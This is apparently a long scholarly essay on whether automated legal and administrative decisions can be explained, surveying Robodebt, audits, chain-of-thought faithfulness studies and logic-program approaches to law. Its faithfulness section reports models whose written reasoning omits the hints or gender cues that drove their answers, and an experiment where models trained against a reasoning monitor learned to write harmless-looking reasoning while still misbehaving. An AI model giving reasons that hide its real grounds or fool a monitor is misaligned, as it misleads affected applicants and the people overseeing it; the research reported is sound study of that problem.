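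The most practical difference between machines and human decision-makers is scale. From 2015 to 2019, an Australian welfare programme called Robodebt took people's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared it with what they had reported. If someone earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, the programme treated her as having earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. It therefore calculated that she owed money. In 2020 the government agreed to refund repayments on about 470,000 debts. A careless official could have made the same mistake, but in far fewer cases. The calculation was simple arithmetic, so opacity was not the problem.

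Consistency is harmful only when it repeats a mistake. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that every language model it tested on criminal sentencing stayed closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did. The study treats this as greater accuracy, though it acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence. A defendant would prefer that the sentence not depend on which judge is sitting that day. But if the average is too harsh on some group, a model that reproduces it will be too harsh on every member of that group, whereas some of them might have come before a more lenient human judge.

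### One standard for both

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues made the best-known case for holding machines and humans to the same standard in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They argue that people demand so much of machines because they overestimate how transparent humans are. People explain one another's actions by citing beliefs and aims rather than describing brains, and Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of automated decisions should be given at the same level. A stricter rule could also do harm if it prevented the use of a system that decides better than the people it would replace.

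The Finnish credit case supports them on this last point. The scoring system assigned points to each language, so the tribunal could establish that the lender marked applicants down for their mother tongue. A clerk with the same prejudice would have left no such record, and her letter to the applicant would probably have given a more acceptable reason.

Treating people and machines equally is a good rule for what a justification must contain, because a refused applicant needs the same facts and grounds whichever one refused her. The rule works less well for deciding whether to believe the justification, since the evidence that it is genuine has to come from different sources for a person and a machine.

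### A stricter standard for machines

The law accepts thin reasons from people partly because it has other checks on their decisions. It selects and trains judges, lets the parties argue in front of them, and allows appeals to another judge, who may see the case differently. Juries give no reasons, but twelve people have to agree after discussing the evidence. If a company replaces all these checks with a model, it seems fair to ask for another safeguard.

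The effort involved also favours a stricter rule for machines. A doctor has to take time to explain a decision, but a computer can save the inputs, the model version and the score for every decision at almost no expense. A language model can also write a persuasive letter in two seconds, and that ease is a reason to be suspicious of the letter. An official who invents a false ground has to spend time doing it and risks someone finding emails that reveal it.

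The most defensible stricter standard for machines would therefore require better evidence rather than longer explanations. A lender that cites an applicant's debts to explain a decision could be required to keep the records needed to show that its system used those debts and that no undisclosed input also affected the decision. Judges cannot provide equivalent proof, but it would be odd to excuse a lender that can provide it just because humans cannot.

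A stricter standard for machines can still be too strict. If the law required every machine to show each step of its computation in a form people could follow, it would exclude most learned models and leave the decisions to officials who could not meet that requirement either. That would be a bad result when a wrong decision does little harm and the applicant can easily get a second opinion.

### Testing instead of explaining

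Wasserman Rozen and colleagues go further and say policymakers should look for alternatives to the right to an explanation. The obvious candidates are testing, independent audits and human review.

This approach works well on machines. Spamann and his colleagues needed 299 judges to measure the effect of a defendant's character, and still got a result of only borderline statistical significance, because they couldn't make the same judge decide the same case twice without remembering it. With a lender's model, an auditor can take one refused man, change the recorded gender and run the model again. She can do the same for every applicant that year in a morning. She doesn't need an explanation from the lender, so a persuasive one can't mislead her.

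Audits have their own weaknesses. One is that they depend on someone carrying them out properly. Since 2023 New York City has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly audit that compares selection rates between groups. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the audit reports a ratio of 0.75 for women. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), looked at 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers have considerable freedom to decide whether the law covers their tools. The ratio also doesn't show why fewer women were selected, or whether the tool chose the right people.

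Human review of automated decisions may add little. In a 2022 paper, Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them. A reviewer who does intervene brings back the human weaknesses that the machine was supposed to remove, perhaps including a dislike of the defendant. Posner still wants a person to decide the closest cases: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." He is concerned with who should answer for a choice that the law leaves open, and greater accuracy would not resolve that concern.

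An audit also can't do much for an individual. If an auditor had found Dun & Bradstreet's scores accurate on average and equally fair to men and women, CK would still not have known whether the company had entered her correct date of birth, or why it thought she could not pay 10 euros a month.

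## Is a language model's written reasoning the explanation that was asked for?

If a company asked a language model whether CK was likely to pay 10 euros a month, the model could answer in sentences that list facts about her, state a rule, apply it and reach a conclusion. This written reasoning, or chain of thought, uses ordinary words, comes in steps and can cite the law, so it looks far more like a court judgment than a list of SHAP scores does.

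The written reasoning may also be part of how the model reaches its answer. A language model computes each new piece of text from everything before it, including its own earlier sentences. Suppose it must find the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 centimetres. Once it has written that the third side is 13, it can use that number in the sum. That step in the argument is then also a step in the computation, as it would be in a program that follows written rules.

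But the model might work out the answer from the question alone and then write steps that lead to it. A reader would see the same text either way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has asked whether Claude is sometimes "fabricating a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion".

### Four conditions

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. A lender's language model might write, for example, that an applicant has missed a payment, that the lender refuses anyone who has missed one, and that it therefore refuses her.

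- Causal relevance requires each step to make a difference. If someone changes the text to say that she has never missed a payment, and the model still refuses her, that step did nothing.
- Causal dependence requires the conclusion to come from the reasoning. The text would fail this condition if a manager had left a note in the file telling the model to refuse her, and the model followed the note while writing about missed payments.
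- Completeness requires the reasoning to disclose everything that critically affected the answer. It would fail if her district had also counted against her.
- Soundness requires the reasoning to be correct by the standards that apply to it, such as logic or law. It would fail if the lender's policy in fact allowed one missed payment.

An explanation can be complete without reporting every calculation. Barez and colleagues accept a simplified account as long as it identifies the important causes and correctly describes how they worked together.

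Soundness fits awkwardly with the other three conditions. Barez and colleagues say that it is not strictly required, because a model may reason badly and report that reasoning accurately, but they then call all four conditions necessary. It seems better to treat soundness as part of justification and the other three as tests of explanation. An accurate account of an unlawful refusal would fail only on soundness, and it would still help the applicant's lawyer challenge the refusal.

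Many researchers assume these conditions hold. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers posted between April 2024 and June 2025 whose abstracts mentioned chain of thought. They used GPT-4o to sort the papers by their claims about it. In 21.7 per cent, the method or a safety argument relied on the written reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. Another 15.2 per cent presented the reasoning to people as an explanation but did not rely on it for a method or safety argument.

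Reliance was more common in papers on medicine (14 of 35) and autonomous robots (14 of 37). In law and finance it was 3 of 13, too few papers to say much about the field. The overall percentages are estimates because GPT-4o had only excerpts of each paper, but Barez and colleagues checked the papers in these three fields more closely.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers usually test completeness by adding a detail to a question that should not affect the answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions that detail. Barez and colleagues describe an early example from 2023, in which Miles Turpin and colleagues put the correct option in the same position throughout a prompt, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on some tasks. The models' written reasoning gave detailed arguments for the wrong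 answers and never mentioned the position.

In the same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depended on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. When they deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of thought about the square root of 144, the model still answered 12, so its answer had not depended on that step, even though the step was true.

Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues gave two such models questions with a hint at an answer in the prompt. The models usually adopted the suggested answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. James Chua and Owain Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned such hints 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. Training in reasoning therefore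 seems to help, but the result also seems to depend heavily on the hints, since DeepSeek-R1's rate differed between the two studies.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Barez and colleagues, the paper found that the model added 36 and 59 partly by calculation and partly with something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the result, the model described adding the digits and carrying, as children learn at school. People rationalise in much the same way. The mismatch is harmless in arithmetic, because anyone can check the sum, but a refused applicant cannot independently check what her answer should have been.

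Barez and colleagues think the design of these models makes such mismatches likely. A model carries out many calculations at once, and several may lead to the same answer, while a chain of thought is written as a single sequence of steps. They concede that much of the evidence for this account comes from smaller models.

### Does an omission make the reasoning unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. Any short account of a model's many calculations has to leave something out. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, finding that at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought did not mention a hint that had changed the answer.

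In one of their other tests on those same chains, they replaced the whole text with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in 60 per cent for one combination of model and hint. In those cases the reasoning had affected the answer, although it did not mention the hint.

To find out how much of a hint's influence passes through the reasoning, they compared the probabilities that a model gives to the hinted answer. Let *q* be the question, *h* the hint, *r* the reasoning that the model writes without the hint, and *r*ₕ the reasoning that it writes with it. Averaged over the questions,

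*direct effect* = P(*q* with *h*, *r*) − P(*q*, *r*)

*indirect effect* = P(*q*, *r*ₕ) − P(*q*, *r*)

Suppose a model gives option C a 10 per cent chance without a hint. If it gives C a 40 per cent chance after reading reasoning that was written with the hint, but without seeing the hint itself, the hint has an indirect effect of 30 percentage points through the reasoning. When the hint was that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three models, even when the reasoning did not mention the professor.

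Zaman and Srivastava also ran each question many times. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the professor was close to 90 per cent, but for the other two it stayed below 50 per cent. They take the increase as a sign that the models leave the hint out for brevity. But a model that mentioned the professor in only 13 per cent of its attempts would also reach about 90 per cent over 16 independent attempts. They reply that repetition alone does not produce a high figure, because the models almost never mentioned two other kinds of hint, however many attempts they made. That is a fair point about the measure, but a refused applicant receives only one letter, which may leave out what influenced the decision.

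They also acknowledge that most of the models were small and that the program that judged whether a chain mentioned the hint was often wrong. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the tests, with three dots and with selective "unlearning" of single steps, on chains containing none of the hint's words.

The experiments show that reasoning can affect an answer without mentioning what shaped the reasoning. In the lender's case, the manager's note might make the model's reasoning focus on the missed payment, which might then lead to the refusal. An engineer could learn something from that reasoning, but the applicant would still not know about the note, which she would most want to contest. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, and Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that every chain of thought is faithful, so they disagree less than their titles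 suggest.

Training models to write better-looking reasoning could make that reasoning even less reliable as an explanation. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues, who rewarded models partly on how a monitor judged their chains of thought. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave. A lender that trained its model to produce reasons its lawyers liked would run a similar risk.

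### The same facts under a different law

Legal arguments allow a more direct test than planted hints, because they name the rule that is supposed to decide the case. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, checked whether changing the rule changes the verdict. In their illustration, prison staff read a detainee's private medical correspondence without his consent. A model must decide whether this violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then whether the same facts violated Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. If it applies the articles, it should find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3.

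Sadhu and colleagues tested seven open models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, one of them trained for legal reasoning. They used four collections of legal texts and, for most comparisons, 30 cases per model. They instructed the models to reason step by step, name the legal authority they relied on and end with a verdict. For the US Supreme Court opinions, "authority" meant only a subject area, such as criminal procedure.

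The models named the right authority in 66.7 to 100 per cent of answers. The instructions required a name and the question usually contained it, which makes these rates less impressive. The table shows how often the verdict changed, as a range across models. Its last column covers only cases where the two questions have different correct answers.

| Texts | What changed | Verdict changed, all cases | Verdict changed, correct answers differ |
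|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg cases | Article 8 → Article 3 | 31.0–58.6% | 21.4–53.3% |
| US Supreme Court opinions | Criminal procedure → economic activity | 30.0–76.7% | 33.3–66.7% |
| Confidentiality agreements | Notice of forced disclosure → no solicitation | 43.3–50.0% | 50.0–66.7% |
| Precedents cited in US judgments | Name of the precedent → "Doe v. Roe" | 0.0–21.7% | Not tested |

The figures for all cases are weak evidence by themselves, because the correct verdict can be the same under two different articles. In half of the Strasbourg cases, the court had found no violation of Article 8. If it also found no violation of Article 3, "no violation" was the correct verdict under both articles. Even a flawless judge might therefore have changed the verdict in only about half of the 30 cases.

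The last column avoids this problem. A model that applied the law correctly would change its verdict every time, and none came close. Ordinary mistakes could explain some of the shortfall. Qwen3-8B, one of the better models, was right in 89 per cent of the Strasbourg cases it answered. If it were equally accurate about both articles, and its errors were independent, it would be right about both in 79 per cent of cases and wrong about both in 1 per cent, so its verdict would change in about 80 per cent. Its verdict changed in 48 per cent, so such mistakes do not seem to explain the whole shortfall, although this comparison is rough because it uses only 30 cases.

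To check whether any change to a question would alter the verdict, Sadhu and colleagues also reworded the question about Article 8 without changing its meaning. The verdict changed in 13.8 to 23.3 per cent of cases, compared with 31.0 to 58.6 per cent when the same five models were switched to Article 3. The article therefore had some effect beyond the wording, but a defendant would still have reason to worry that a paraphrase can reverse the verdict.

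In a further check, the researchers replaced the second article with a placeholder with no legal standing. Two of the five models changed their Strasbourg verdicts more often for the placeholder than for Article 3. This result is hard to interpret, because a model that sensibly found no violation of a meaningless provision would also have changed its verdict wherever it had found a violation of Article 8.

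The low figures for precedents are the weakest evidence of unfaithfulness. Each text came from a US judgment that cited an earlier case, and the model had to choose which of five statements described what that case had decided. Sadhu and colleagues replaced only the earlier case's name. A good lawyer could often choose correctly without the name, because the surrounding text describes the legal point. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the precedent.

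Sadhu and colleagues also tried to find when each model settled on a verdict, by decoding its internal numbers at the end of every sentence. In the Strasbourg cases, the reasoning of every model they examined this way mentioned the article before the verdict settled, usually in the opening sentence. After that point, it mentioned the article again in only 20 to 70 per cent of cases. They suggest that the models mention the law routinely and then base their verdicts mainly on the facts. They admit that their method could not detect a verdict formed before the end of the first sentence, and that a model may go on using an article without repeating its name.

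Larger models were not clearly better. The 70-billion-parameter model changed its verdict more often than any other on the Supreme Court opinions, but was in the middle of the range on the Strasbourg cases. The estimates are imprecise because there were so few cases. For example, one model's rate of 31 per cent has a 95 per cent interval of 14 to 48 per cent. The study also leaves out the leading commercial models.

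Despite these limits, a reviewer should not treat a citation in a model's reasoning as evidence that the cited law affected the verdict. She can learn more by asking the model about a different provision that should change the verdict and checking whether it does.

### Reasons for preferring one candidate

Gender worked like a planted hint when Katie Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, now an old model, to choose between two applicants for a nursing job. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the example. One applicant was a highly intelligent and compassionate 54-year-old man, and the other was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. Over 100 trials, the model preferred the woman 74 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the 54-year-old,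 now a woman, 70 per cent of the time.

None of the explanations gave gender as a reason. Most cited skills, and many cited age. Some gave reasons that would be normal in a rejection letter. In one, the younger applicant was better because of her problem-solving skills. In another, written after the swap, the older applicant had an advantage because of her experience.

Luo and colleagues propose changing the decision rather than the explanation. A second language model deletes from the question any facts that the explanation doesn't credit, and the original model decides again. In the nursing example, the revised question would not mention anyone's gender. Like the rule in *Chenery*, this ties the decision to the grounds that the decision-maker stated.

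Tests of the method used quiz questions with planted hints and questions designed to provoke social bias, not hiring decisions. On the quiz questions, the correlation between the facts that influenced the answers and the facts that the explanations credited rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another. An employer would still have to worry about proxies, since a first name or a women's football club can reveal an applicant's gender. The method could also delete a relevant qualification because the model's explanation omitted it.

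Another way to test a model's stated reason for rejecting someone is to change the fact it cites. If the model writes that an applicant was unsuitable because she has no driving licence, an employer can add a licence to her CV and ask again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried this with quiz questions, where the "candidates" were possible answers, such as films, with short profiles. One model wrote that it rejected a film because the profile did not mention the director's death. After Rastogi inserted a sentence about the death, the model chose that film. Inserting an irrelevant sentence of similar length made no difference.

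The results across all the questions were mixed. In one group of three models choosing among four options, the missing fact moved the choice significantly more than an irrelevant sentence did. The difference was not significant for three other models, or for the first three when they chose among six options. Rastogi's clearest finding was that an irrelevant sentence moved the choice more when added to the rejected option than when added to one the model had not mentioned. This suggests that drawing attention to a rejected option can alone affect the decision.

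In about 32 per cent of the specific rejections, the stated reason was that a fact was missing when it was in the profile. A job applicant rejected for lacking a licence could refute that reason by pointing to the licence on her CV. She still might not get the job, because that may not have been why she was rejected.

### Can a reader predict the next case?

Schauer's view that a reason covers more than one case suggests a test that is fairer to the models. Someone who knows why a model decided one case should be better at predicting how it will decide a similar one. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied this test to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

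In one of their tasks, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. Another language model, the predictor, then has to guess what it will decide about a patient who differs in no more than two respects. The predictor guesses once with the explanation and once without it. Mayne and colleagues measure how much the explanation helps as a share of the possible improvement:

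*gain* = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30 per cent. In 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent and was positive for every model tested.

A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for the same answers. If the model's own explanations were only plausible stories, a stronger model should have written equally useful ones. This is good evidence that written explanations contain some information about how the model decides. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusions with chains of thought.

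Even the most helpful explanations left about two thirds of the predictor's errors uncorrected. Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. Among the leading models the rate was roughly 6 to 9 per cent. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it broke that principle and steered into the men, which lawyers would call unprincipled if a court did it.

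An average gain is also weak evidence about the factor that a particular applicant worries about. In Mayne and colleagues' income task, changes to education or occupation were more likely than others to produce misleading explanations, while changes to sex, race or age were not, which is somewhat reassuring. But when Luo and colleagues used the same measure on questions selected because a planted hint had changed the answer, the explanations made predictions worse. The gain was −8 per cent for one model, which could be chance, and −19 per cent for the other.

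Developers have had trouble measuring faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". They think hint tests become less useful as models improve, because better models are no longer misled by the hints. Anthropic has since released newer models, but a company that used Sonnet 4.5 to decide on applications could not have relied on Anthropic for a good measure of whether the written reasons were faithful.

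### A true reason that leads to a second refusal

A language model may also write the letter when another program has made the decision. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a home it could live in, and either fact is enough for a refusal. Given the rules and the application, the model Gemma-4-12B correctly wrote that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the right regulation. But if the family spent the excess and applied again, the agency would still refuse the family because of the home.

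The invented borrower who waited for her missed payment to disappear was in a similar position. Arunkumar calls an explanation "recourse-valid" if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision, without changing what the person asked for. Let Δ be the set of cited facts, leaving out anything that defines the request itself, and let each *R* be a smallest set of facts that is enough for a refusal. The explanation is recourse-valid exactly when

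Δ ∩ *R* ≠ ∅ for every *R*

The letter must cite at least one fact from every independent reason for the refusal. The family was refused for two such reasons, assets and home, so a letter that cites only the assets fails. If the two reasons shared a fact, a letter that cited that fact alone would pass.

Arunkumar tested 20 models on seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance, student aid and access to computer systems. When several reasons applied, the explanations of the 11 smallest models were recourse-valid in 23 to 70 per cent of cases, compared with 92 to 99 per cent for five commercial models, among them Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The five commercial models averaged 84 per cent when there were four or more independent reasons.

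Checking whether the stated reasons are true does not reveal whether a letter would help. Three language models rated 84 to 89 per cent of the explanations as correct or nearly so, and their ratings barely differed between letters that would help and letters that would not. When Arunkumar asked whether acting on the explanation would work, one of the models, GPT-6 Luna, distinguished the two almost perfectly. A company that has its letters reviewed should therefore ask the reviewer that question.

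Passing this test doesn't guarantee good advice, because the letter may cite the right facts but recommend the wrong change. Arunkumar asked 13 models to write to the applicant and then applied exactly the changes they proposed. The application succeeded in 8 to 56 per cent of cases, depending on the model. These cases were artificial combinations of facts, so the percentages don't show how often real applicants would get bad advice. Some applicants can't do anything about a refusal, for instance if it depends on their citizenship, and Arunkumar did not measure whether the models would tell them so.

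Asking the models to name every rule behind the refusal helped all the open models with much room for improvement. For the three models that Arunkumar examined most closely, computing every reason from the rules and giving the model the complete list worked best. The models then only put those reasons into words, and their explanations were recourse-valid in 95 per cent of cases on average.

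## Can a system be built whose steps are themselves the legal reasons?

Arunkumar's letters helped applicants most when a program worked out every ground for refusal from written rules and the language model only put them into words. Such a program needs no separate explanation, because the rules it applies are also the grounds it would cite. Researchers in AI and law have built such programs since the 1980s. At first they translated the law into rules by hand, and some now use language models to do this.

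### A citizenship act as a program

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes a translation of about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into rules that a computer can execute. Sadri, then a student, did the translation in two months without expert legal help. Each rule has the logical form "A if B and C", which the programming language Prolog uses. To show A, the program tries to show B and C using other rules, stored facts, calculations or answers from the user.

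Under section 1(1) of the Act, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, the father or mother was a citizen or was settled in the country. In slightly simplified form, the rules needed here are:

1. *x* acquires citizenship on date *y* if *x* was born in the UK on *y*, *y* is on or after 1 January 1983, and *x* has a parent who qualifies on *y*.
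2. *x* has a parent who qualifies on *y* if *z* is a parent of *x* and *z* is settled in the UK on *y*.
3. *z* is a parent of *x* if *z* is the mother of *x*.

Suppose Leila was born in Leeds on 10 June 1984. Her mother, Samira, was not a citizen but had settled in the UK.

| Step | Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leila was born in the UK on 10 June 1984. | The user |
| 2 | That date is after 1 January 1983. | A comparison of dates |
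| 3 | Samira is Leila's mother. | The user |
| 4 | Samira is a parent of Leila. | Rule 3 and step 3 |
| 5 | Samira was settled in the UK on 10 June 1984. | The user |
| 6 | Leila has a parent who qualified on that date. | Rule 2, steps 4 and 5 |
| 7 | Leila acquired citizenship on 10 June 1984. | Rule 1, steps 1, 2 and 6 |

The proof is itself the explanation, because its lines describe both the program's computation and the legal argument. An official could copy them into a letter and add the section number. In Alexy's terms, they are the internal justification of the decision. If the answer at step 5 changed to "no", and no other rule helped Leila, the program could not reach step 7.

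The reader also doesn't have to take in the whole proof at once. After the program gives an answer, the reader can type "how" to see the last rule it applied and a numbered list of the conditions it has shown. Typing "how 2" expands the second condition in the same way. A reader who accepts that Samira is Leila's parent can skip that step and look only at the one in dispute. A long proof can therefore still be a concise explanation, unlike a long list of multiplications.

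### Where "settled" comes from

Step 5 rests only on the user's answer of "yes". Section 50 of the Act defines "settled", roughly, as being ordinarily resident in the UK without any limit under immigration law on how long one may stay. A programmer can turn that definition into another rule, splitting step 5 into two steps. But if Samira spent seven months of 1984 nursing her father in Karachi, someone still has to decide whether she was "ordinarily resident", so the new rule has open texture too. The program accepts whatever the user answers, and the proof looks equally complete.

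The Act also has vaguer phrases, such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English". Sergot and colleagues found that these occur only at the lowest level of detail, so the program can assume that they apply and give a qualified answer, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, describes this as bracketing the vague concept, which the user then has to confirm. The reader can see exactly which question the program has not answered, but that question may be the only one the parties disagree about.

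The rules themselves can also be wrong. Section 1(2) treats a newborn found abandoned in the UK as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog normally takes a statement to be false if the program fails to prove it. If this convention is applied carelessly to an infant whose parents are unknown, the program concludes that neither parent qualifies and denies the child citizenship. Sergot and colleagues noticed that this was the opposite of the Act's intended result and rewrote the rule. Otherwise, the program would have produced a proof, with no faulty steps, that section 1(2) did not cover the child.

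### Reasons on both sides

Rules like these suit a statute that defines its terms. Where the law consists largely of earlier decisions, a lawyer more often argues that the present case resembles one decided for the same side. Two American programs, HYPO in the 1980s and CATO in the 1990s, modelled this kind of argument. CATO describes a case by its factors, which are typical patterns of facts that give a reason to decide for one side. *Explaining Factor Ascription*, by Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, illustrates the method with the trade-secrets case *Mason v. Jack Daniels*.

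Tony Mason, who owned a restaurant in Alabama, told a representative of the distillery how he made a cocktail, and sued when the company promoted a similar drink. To win, he had to show that his recipe was a trade secret and that the company had misappropriated it, either by improper means or by breaking a confidence. An explanation in CATO's style begins with the result on each issue: Mason should win because the recipe was a trade secret, the parties had a confidential relationship, and the company obtained the recipe by improper means.

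It then gives the factors for each issue. The factors for the confidential relationship conflict. Mason disclosed the recipe in negotiations (factor F1), which favours the company, but the company knew the recipe was confidential (F21), which favours Mason. An earlier case, *Forest Labs v. Formulations*, established that F21 is the stronger reason. The explanation therefore cites *Forest Labs* and gives the company's knowledge as the reason a confidential relationship existed, even though Mason disclosed the recipe in negotiations.

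A precedent used in this way amounts to three rules, as Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, describe:

- if the owner disclosed the information in negotiations, there is normally no confidential relationship;
- if the other side knew it was confidential, there normally is one;
- if both apply, the second rule prevails.

These steps can represent competing reasons, which Rotolo and Sartor thought purely deductive models could not capture. The company's lawyer can also challenge a specific step, by denying that her client knew the recipe was confidential or by arguing that *Forest Labs* differed in some important way. A list of SHAP scores might also show that F1 counts against Mason and F21 for him, but it would not contain the precedent that ranks them.

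Prajescu and Confalonieri conclude that models of argument offer the best basis for explaining legal AI, though they list testing with judges among the remaining work. Mumford and colleagues point to a more basic gap, which is that the explanation takes the factors as given, when the losing side may care most about why the court found that a factor was present.

In *Arco Industries v. Chemcast*, the factors all favoured the defendant: outsiders and competitors knew the information, and anyone could work it out by taking the product apart. But Arco had argued that a patent made its grommet (a sealing ring) unique and that Chemcast had copied it. The court compared the patent closely with Chemcast's product, found that the product lacked a particular recess, and rejected the argument. Arco needed an explanation of that finding, which a list of only the factors present would leave out.

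Mumford and colleagues suggest letting the reader ask "why?" about each factor in an explanation and "why not?" about each missing one. Sometimes the answer is simple. If an earlier case held that 15 months is a long absence, then 17 months is one too. They doubt that such a simple answer would work for the grommet.

### A model that finds the facts and rules that decide

People had to list the factors for HYPO and CATO by hand, which is impractical for thousands of cases. *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction* (Branting, 2020) describes an approach in which a learned model finds legally relevant features in the text of a case, and a second, transparent model uses them to reach the result. Branting's reason for this design is that explaining a program's steps helps people with legal disputes only if the steps use legally meaningful concepts or refer to the facts.

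One of his examples is a system for disputes about domain names. A trademark owner must show, among other things, that the disputed name is identical or confusingly similar to the mark. The system has a separate learned model for each of 46 factual features, such as whether the disputed name includes the whole trademark or adds an insult to it. If a company called Acme complains about acmestinks.com, the added insult supports a finding of confusing similarity. If a complaint is too weak, the system can list the features that would have supported it and illustrate each one with passages from past cases.

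The result now follows from steps a lawyer would recognise, but the opaque calculation has moved to the models that decide which features the text contains. A reader can easily check whether a domain name includes a trademark, so it hardly matters how the model detected it. Branting's other example is benefits for American veterans, where the rules require a causal connection between an injury in service and a present disability. If a learned model decides that question from medical reports, it has decided the part of the case most likely to be in dispute, and applying the rule afterwards adds little to the explanation.

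Mumford and colleagues planned a similar system, in which a language model would identify factors and a structure drawn up by legal experts would weigh them. They hoped that the model's attention weights would show which sentences justified each factor. That hope seems optimistic given what Pruthi's team did with attention maps. Their better argument for the design is that inferring a factor from a sentence is a much smaller step than inferring a verdict from a whole file, so an explanation of the smaller step may be easier to accept, though they say this needs testing.

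### Letting a language model do the translation

Language models have made a more ambitious version possible, in which the model translates the facts, and perhaps the law, into logic. A separate program called a solver then derives the answer. The solver does not make logical mistakes, so any errors come from the model's translation or from rules that people wrote.

Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, tested this on SARA, a collection of short American tax cases. People had already written the statutes in Prolog, so each language model translated only the facts and the question. Twelve models also answered the same questions directly when given the statutes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last two columns cover yes-or-no questions that need no calculation, such as whether someone counts as a dependant.

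| Model | Tax owed, direct | Tax owed, Prolog | Yes or no, direct | Yes or no, Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 82 | 85 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 49 | 90 | 88 | 78 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 88 | 86 | 80 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81 | 88 | 92 | 80 |
| Range for all 12 | 8–82 | 72–90 | 83–92 | 76–81 |

Translating the cases into Prolog improved every model's results on the tax calculations but worsened them on the yes-or-no cases. According to *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), hand-written Prolog solves the SARA cases perfectly. The mistakes in the Prolog columns must therefore come almost entirely from translating the facts or the question, which failed in roughly 10 to 28 per cent of the tax calculations and 19 to 24 per cent of the yes-or-no cases.

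The direct scores may overstate the models' ability, because some of the test was probably in their training data. When Kordjamshidi and colleagues changed the amounts in both the cases and the statutes, GPT-5's direct score on yes-or-no questions that involve calculation fell from 98 to 73 per cent, while its score with Prolog stayed at 95. But o4-mini's Prolog score on the tax calculations fell from 85 to 70 per cent after the same change, although the amounts should not affect how accurately a model translates the text into Prolog.

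A solver also makes it easier for a system to decline to answer. Kordjamshidi and colleagues report that, in the 2025 study, GPT-5 alone calculated 76 per cent of tax bills correctly and got the other 24 per cent wrong. A version with human-written rules, which gave no answer when the generated program failed a check, got 50 per cent right and 2 per cent wrong. An official would have to deal with the remaining 48 per cent, but a taxpayer would probably prefer that to a confident mistake.

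### Contract clauses

Contracts are harder to translate, because their language is looser and nobody has written the rules out in advance. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) gave five models clauses from real confidentiality agreements, each with a statement that might follow from the clause, contradict it, or do neither. The methods for classifying the statements included answering directly, translating the clause and statement into logic and then giving the answer the model claimed a solver would reach, and running a real solver on the translation. When generated code failed, the model had three chances to repair it.

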